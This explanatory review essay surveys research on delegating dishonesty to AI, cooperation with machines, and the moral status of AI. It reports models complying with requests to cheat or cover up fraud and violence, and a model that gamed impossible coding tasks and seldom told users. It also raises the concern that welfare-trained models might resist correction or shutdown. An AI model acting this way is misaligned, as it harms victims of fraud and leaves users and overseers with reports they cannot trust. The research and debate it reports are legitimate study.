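Bonnefon and colleagues expected delegation to machines to encourage dishonesty for several reasons. A machine puts distance between the *principal*, the person who delegates, and the victim. Its workings are hard to understand, so the principal can plausibly deny having wanted the harm. The principal can also give ambiguous instructions, naming a desired result and avoiding asking how the machine achieves it. Harm can also occur without bad intent, as when sellers adopt pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high together.

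Two of the review's authors later took part in a large test of these ideas. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used the *die-roll task*. Participants see a die roll, report the number and earn that many US cents. Over the ten rolls in this version, an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who always reported a six earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to instruct a simple program through one of three interfaces:

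- **Rules:** the participant stated which number to report for each possible roll.
- **Training data:** the participant chose one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, partly dishonest or always six.
- **Goal:** the participant set a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Honesty fell to about 75% with rules, 50% with training data and 15% with the goal dial. In a second study, people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results were similar. The drop with rules surprised the researchers, because writing down a false report leaves little room for denial.

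The 15% needs some care because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a participant who nudged it slightly towards profit counted as a partial cheat. The main findings still held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of these categories. The stakes were also tiny, so the percentages may not apply to a company's accounts.

### Would a human refuse?

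People now usually instruct AI models in ordinary language, as they would a human assistant. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for both a human and a machine, and found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. About a quarter of the instructions requested some cheating, roughly the same share as with rules. Instructions in ordinary language thus did not produce the steep fall in honesty seen with particular other interfaces.

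The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that human delegates complied with 42% of requests to cheat fully, even though they earned a bonus for following instructions, while OpenAI's GPT-4 complied with 93%. The gap remained when the researchers gave each kind of delegate instructions written for the other.

In a second task, closer to ordinary life, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their earnings, knowing that a 35% tax would go to the Red Cross. Here principals did ask machines to cheat slightly more, telling them to declare 83% of income on average, compared with 85% for human agents. Human agents complied with 26% of requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 complied with 61%.

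Köbis and colleagues also tried *guardrails*, instructions meant to stop a model from cheating. They tested a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting. Each appeared either in the system prompt, which the model's operator writes, or at the end of the user's message. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 refused most requests under all six combinations. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 still complied with most requests unless the prohibition was at the end of the user's message. Putting a safeguard there is awkward because a company would have to foresee each kind of cheating and add a warning to its customers' messages.

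### Newer models

Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and later tests used different tasks. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers instructed AI agents to cover up fraud and violence to protect a company's profits. GPT-5.2 always refused, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied in most runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused consistently, although it had complied with 98% of requests to cheat at dice. A model's refusal to help with a serious crime is therefore poor evidence that it would refuse to inflate an expense claim. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) also found differences between models. GPT, Gemini and Claude models objected to an instruction to fabricate a report, while DeepSeek's model complied.

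*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) reports that models sometimes help with requests that they can identify, when asked, as violations of research integrity. They refused more often when the system prompt told them to consider research norms before answering, which is more encouraging than the weak effect of system prompts in the die-roll task.

A model may also cheat when nobody has asked it to. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120, and clearly explained the problem to the user in only 19 of those 103. It had never chosen the shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, so a buyer who relies on a model's answers to ethical questions could be badly misled about how it behaves at work.

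None of these experiments repeated the die-roll or tax task, so they cannot show whether the gap between human and machine compliance has narrowed. But they suggest the gap now depends heavily on the model and the request.

Much of the advice from Köbis and colleagues concerns the people who instruct the machines. They say designers should avoid interfaces that let users claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret an instruction. A sales tool, for example, could make its user state which claims it may make, instead of offering a dial for profit. They also recommend letting users do the task themselves, perhaps by default, and 74% of participants said they would prefer to do so in future. This option may reduce how much people delegate, but in the die-roll study that offered it, those who delegated cheated about as much as people who had to delegate.

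### Writing through a machine

A person can also take part in a conversation directly but let a machine alter their words, voice or face, which researchers call *AI-mediated communication*. Bonnefon and colleagues cite studies in which people who used machines to write for them seemed less trustworthy to others. Two used invented emails and Airbnb profiles, and a third used real text conversations.

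Researchers know much less about what writers gain from using a machine when nobody notices, or how much of that gain remains if they disclose it. Bonnefon and colleagues contrast someone who secretly has a machine write posts in support of gender equality with someone who announces that a machine removes gender bias from everything they post. If readers trust both of them less, a rule that requires disclosure will penalise the honest user and give the secret user a reason to keep quiet.

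## Do people cooperate with machines and care what happens to them?

People do not always treat machines as they would treat a person. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) note that drivers are more likely to deny the right of way to an automated car than to a human driver, and that some of Walmart's suppliers now negotiate with an AI agent. If people push in front of the car or mislead the agent, both will work less well than their makers expected, however capable they are.

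### The machine penalty

People cooperate with machines in games played for money, but less than they do with humans. Bonnefon and colleagues give the size of this machine penalty in four games that participants played only once.

| | With a human | With a machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust game:** second players who returned the first player's trust | 75% | 34% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** players who cooperated | 49% | 36% |
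| **Dictator game:** share of the money given away | 39% | 16% |
| **Public good game:** share of the money put into the pool | 55% | 40% |

The trust game and prisoner's dilemma figures come from Americans Karpus and colleagues studied in 2021. These participants expected machines to cooperate about as often as humans, so fear of being cheated does not explain why they cooperated less with machines. Many expected the machine to be generous and took advantage of it. The gap is wider in the trust game, perhaps because some people in the prisoner's dilemma defect out of caution against humans as well as machines.

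People might lose their reluctance with practice. Testing this requires a game with many rounds, in which a machine may play differently from a person. Participants would then react to its strategy as well as to the fact that it is a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), a team that included Bonnefon, avoided this problem by deceiving some participants. According to Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot, and the researchers told them either the truth or a lie about which it was.

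Bonnefon and colleagues compare two groups of human pairs from this experiment, one in which both players knew they were facing a human and one in which both believed they were facing a machine. Cooperation declined over 50 rounds in both groups, and it stayed lower by about the same amount in the second. No machine played in any of these games, so the gap must have come from the belief. The gap may still overstate the effect of one person's belief, because both players in a pair held it and each could have been responding to the other's reluctance to cooperate.

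Most experiments on cooperation with machines don't tell participants what happens to the machine's earnings. According to Bonnefon and colleagues, the rest have pretended that the machine keeps its earnings, reminded participants that it has no use for them, or said that a human will receive them.

Participants seem to care who benefits from a machine's earnings. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew that its earnings would go to another person. In their own games, the machine's points benefited nobody. A second player who made the selfish choice against a human left that person with 70 fewer points, while the same choice against a machine harmed no one. People's lower cooperation with machines may therefore be partly a sensible response to the game, and the gap could shrink when the machine clearly represents a person, such as a passenger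 in a driverless taxi.

### Making machines seem human

Making machines slightly more like people does little to increase cooperation, according to the experiments that Bonnefon and colleagues review. Participants cooperated no more with an egg-shaped robot with eyes than with one that looked like an insect. Giving a robot sad or angry eyes and recorded sighs and laughter had no detectable effect either.

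People can cooperate less with a robot that looks more human. In a study of 80 robot faces ranging from wholly mechanical to wholly human, people cooperated least with those about two-thirds of the way to human. Bonnefon and colleagues attribute this to the *uncanny valley*, the unease people feel at something that looks almost human. In other experiments, more lifelike robots did not eliminate the cooperation penalty.

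The few successful attempts to get people to cooperate with openly artificial machines relied on making the machines look female, with hints of long hair or breasts. Bonnefon and colleagues object that this exploits and helps perpetuate the stereotype that women are nurturing and uncompetitive.

People cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine. A machine can avoid this by passing for a human, which is easy online, where it can use a synthetic face. In the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, people cooperated more with disguised bots than with humans, but the bots lost this advantage when the researchers disclosed what they were. But codes of AI ethics typically forbid machines to pose as people.

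Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The notice must be clear and come at the start of the first interaction. Providers may omit it only where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and the Commission wants this exception read narrowly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

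The Act also gives some providers until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, but that grace period does not extend to the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. The duty covers systems built for a genuine two-way exchange, which would include a chatbot that haggles with suppliers but probably not a driverless car that gives way at a junction. A company that wants Europeans to cooperate with its chatbot therefore now has to win cooperation from people who know they are talking to a machine.

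Bonnefon and colleagues regard machines as newcomers to social life. They would rather experiment with new norms that might develop around machines than keep trying to make machines resemble people. Reddit users already congratulate some bots for good behaviour and report others to moderators. The review proposes research on new norms but does not say what they should be. One possible norm comes from an experiment that Yasseri and colleagues cite, in which rewards and punishments reduced participants' bias against partners they believed were machines.

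### Is the penalty weaker in Japan?

Most of the early experiments took place in Western countries. In their 2025 paper, Karpus and colleagues compared their American results with those of 600 people in Japan. In the trust game, 56% of the Japanese second players returned a machine's trust and 66% returned a human's. In the prisoner's dilemma, 42% cooperated with a machine and 41% with a human. Neither difference was statistically significant.

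This is weak evidence that Japan has no machine penalty. Karpus and colleagues calculated that if there was a real gap of the size they observed across the two games, their study had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The trust game provides better evidence that the penalty is smaller in Japan than in the United States, but the prisoner's dilemma results are inconclusive on that point. The researchers collected the Japanese data in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so attitudes in both countries may have changed since then.

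Guilt is one possible reason for the difference. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited a cooperative machine rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, and Americans at 0.7. Americans who had exploited a human rated theirs at 1.5. But the researchers asked after the game, so they can't tell whether expecting to feel guilty restrained anyone. They also suggest that Japanese participants may have cared more about their reputation, or imagined a person who would benefit from the machine's success.

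### Machines that talk before they play

Machines in the older experiments mostly could not hold a conversation. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to build agents that could, and recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. Each participant played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner every time. Before choosing, the two players each sent two messages. Some participants played other humans and the rest played agents with one of three personas:

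- **Selfish:** the agent tried to maximise its own payoff.
- **Cooperative:** the agent tried to help its partner and almost always cooperated.
- **Fair:** the agent balanced its own interest against the common one, with slightly more weight on its own.

Among participants who knew from the start whether their partners were humans or machines, those who played with fair agents cooperated about as much as those who played with humans (*d* = 0.11, a difference chance could easily explain). Those who played with cooperative agents cooperated clearly less (by 0.52), and those who played with selfish agents less still (by 0.97).

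People therefore took advantage of an agent they could rely on to be kind. This need not be prejudice against machines, because people might also exploit a human who was always kind, and the experiment had no group with such a partner. Wang and colleagues also ran a version in which participants knew only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans", and the main results were the same, which suggests that how the agents behaved mattered more than the label.

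Some of the penalty remained even with fair agents. Participants agreed to cooperate with them more often than with humans, but also broke the agreement more often. The fair agents sometimes broke their promises too, and across all the agents, people cooperated most with those that did so occasionally. The agents differed in many other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that occasional cheating increases cooperation. Designing agents to cheat occasionally would also be another remedy with an ethical problem.

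*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) found high cooperation in games with a model that seldom defected. In the study, 234 participants at two British universities played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After every round, each game had an 80% chance of continuing with the same partner. Participants who played GPT-5.2 without chat cooperated in 49% of rounds. When they could chat with it once, before the first round, they cooperated in 84%. Chatting before every round raised this only to 85%.

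Unlike the one-shot games, repeated games give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. In this experiment, mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points a round and mutual defection 17, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 37. Games lasted five rounds on average. If the partner cooperates until betrayed and then always defects, steady cooperation earns an average of 5 × 30 = 150 points, while defecting from the start earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. The chat may simply have assured participants that the AI would cooperate, so the 84% is little evidence of whether they cared what happened to it.

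A fourth group chatted with another human before every round. They cooperated about 8 percentage points less than people who chatted as often with the AI, a borderline statistically significant difference. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that there is no sign of a machine penalty once people can talk. But they had no human pairs who played without chatting, so they cannot say whether the 49% reflects a penalty or is the rate at which two humans would have cooperated without chatting. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, a single chat between humans raised cooperation by 53 points, compared with 35 here, but random errors in what players saw of each other's moves make that comparison rough.

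Location also complicates the comparisons. At Lancaster the researchers ran both treatments in which the AI could chat, and at Birmingham they ran the silent and human-partner treatments. They expect no difference between the two groups of students, and the choice of campus is unlikely to explain a 35-point effect, though it could more easily explain the 8-point advantage over human partners.

GPT-5.2 also retaliated when people defected. It nearly always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, but its play most resembled *tit-for-tat*, copying the partner's last move. Like the fair agents in the Chinese study, it was cooperative but hard to exploit. This may matter for driverless cars, because other drivers can exploit a car that always gives way, though a car can hardly retaliate in traffic. For an agent that negotiates, the safer lesson is to open with a clear offer and stand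 by it, and to carry out any stated consequence if the other side breaks its word.

These experiments do not show that the penalty has disappeared. Yasseri and colleagues still called it a recurrent finding in October 2026, and suggested that people can respond to a machine's cooperation without feeling as obliged to return it as they would with a person. Conversation may compensate for that weaker obligation without removing it, which would explain why Wang and colleagues' participants cooperated with fair agents as often as with people but broke more promises to the agents.

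### Discomfort at seeing a robot hurt

People can cooperate with a machine without believing that it has feelings. Wang and colleagues' participants rated the fair agents well below humans on the capacity to feel, but still cooperated with them. People can also sympathize with a machine that they know has no feelings.

Bonnefon and colleagues describe several experiments on empathy for robots. Participants showed physical signs of discomfort when they watched someone punch and choke a robot shaped like a baby dinosaur, or cut a robotic hand with a knife. Others hesitated when the experimenter asked them to hit a robot, or to knock down a tower of blocks that a robot had built and appeared to care about. When an actor working for the researchers insulted a robot and handled it roughly, participants were likely to ask him to stop.

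People may react this way without making any judgement about what robots deserve. A person may flinch because the scene resembles violence against an animal, or object because the attacker's behaviour is unpleasant to watch. The robots in these experiments also had bodies, and most could be hit or cut. Someone who winces when a toy dinosaur is hit may feel nothing when reading insults typed to a chatbot.

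### How much moral concern people grant

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked people directly about moral status. They had 975 Americans rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock to an adult human, on scales from 0 to 100. Each participant saw a picture and a short description of 13 of the 26. To measure moral concern, the researchers asked how wrong it would be to harm each one and how much it deserved to be treated with moral concern.

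Participants gave every AI system less moral concern than an ant. Among the AI systems, the robot vacuum cleaner Roomba scored lowest, at 18, and Jennie, a robotic puppy built to comfort people, scored highest, at 36. A rock scored 12 and an adult human 95. On the capacity to feel pain and pleasure, Jennie again scored highest among the AI systems, at only 17, and ChatGPT's score was statistically indistinguishable from a rock's.

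People were much readier to hold machines to moral standards, a contrast that mind perception predicts. Tesla's Full Self-Driving car scored 55 for moral agency, about the same as a chimpanzee. Moral agency covered how wrong it would be for the car to harm someone and how far it would deserve to be held responsible.

Ladak and colleagues found that ratings of a machine's moral standing rose more than twice as steeply with its perceived capacity to feel as with its perceived capacity to plan. A company could therefore make people care more about a product by making it look more able to feel, as Jennie's lifelike movements may do, without giving it any more capacity to feel. The scores for concern may also partly reflect respect for property. Smashing a stranger's Roomba is wrong whether or not it can feel, and the Roomba did not score reliably higher than a hard drive.

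Ladak and colleagues summarise earlier surveys that had similar results, though a minority of respondents disagreed. In one representative American survey, 10% of people believed that ChatGPT was sentient and 20% believed that at least some existing AI was. In another study, people ranked AI and robots below apple trees and murderers in moral concern. When researchers asked about 11 possible rights for AI systems, people supported only protection from cruelty, and only weakly.

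### The dispute over cruelty to AI models

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic, the large AI company that develops the Claude models, announced a protection of that kind. Starting on 12 November, it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards the models. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), the ban applies only in extreme cases and leaves users free to vent ordinary frustration, write dark fiction or do research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

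That uncertainty is the best argument for the ban. It prevents some harm if the models can be harmed, and users lose very little either way, because few people have a good reason to be cruel to a chatbot at length.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026) reports that in December he called protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous". He argues that models will become very hard to control if developers tell them during training that their welfare matters, presumably because they might then put their own interests ahead of people's instructions.

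Public opinion cannot settle whether he is right about suffering, but his warning about control does not depend on the answer, because a model could learn to defend its own welfare whether or not it has any. The warning is about what developers teach their models. The ban only limits what users may do, so a company could adopt it without telling a model in training that its welfare matters. Researchers could test the warning by training otherwise identical models with and without statements that their welfare matters, then comparing how readily they accept correction or shutdown.

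The ban might also be justified by its effects on people alone. Karpus and colleagues suggest that how people treat machines may spill over into how they treat each other. If cruelty to chatbots made users crueller to people, a company would have a reason to forbid it even if Suleyman is right that the chatbots feel nothing. Karpus and colleagues did not test for this spillover, and their participants took points from a machine but did not abuse it.
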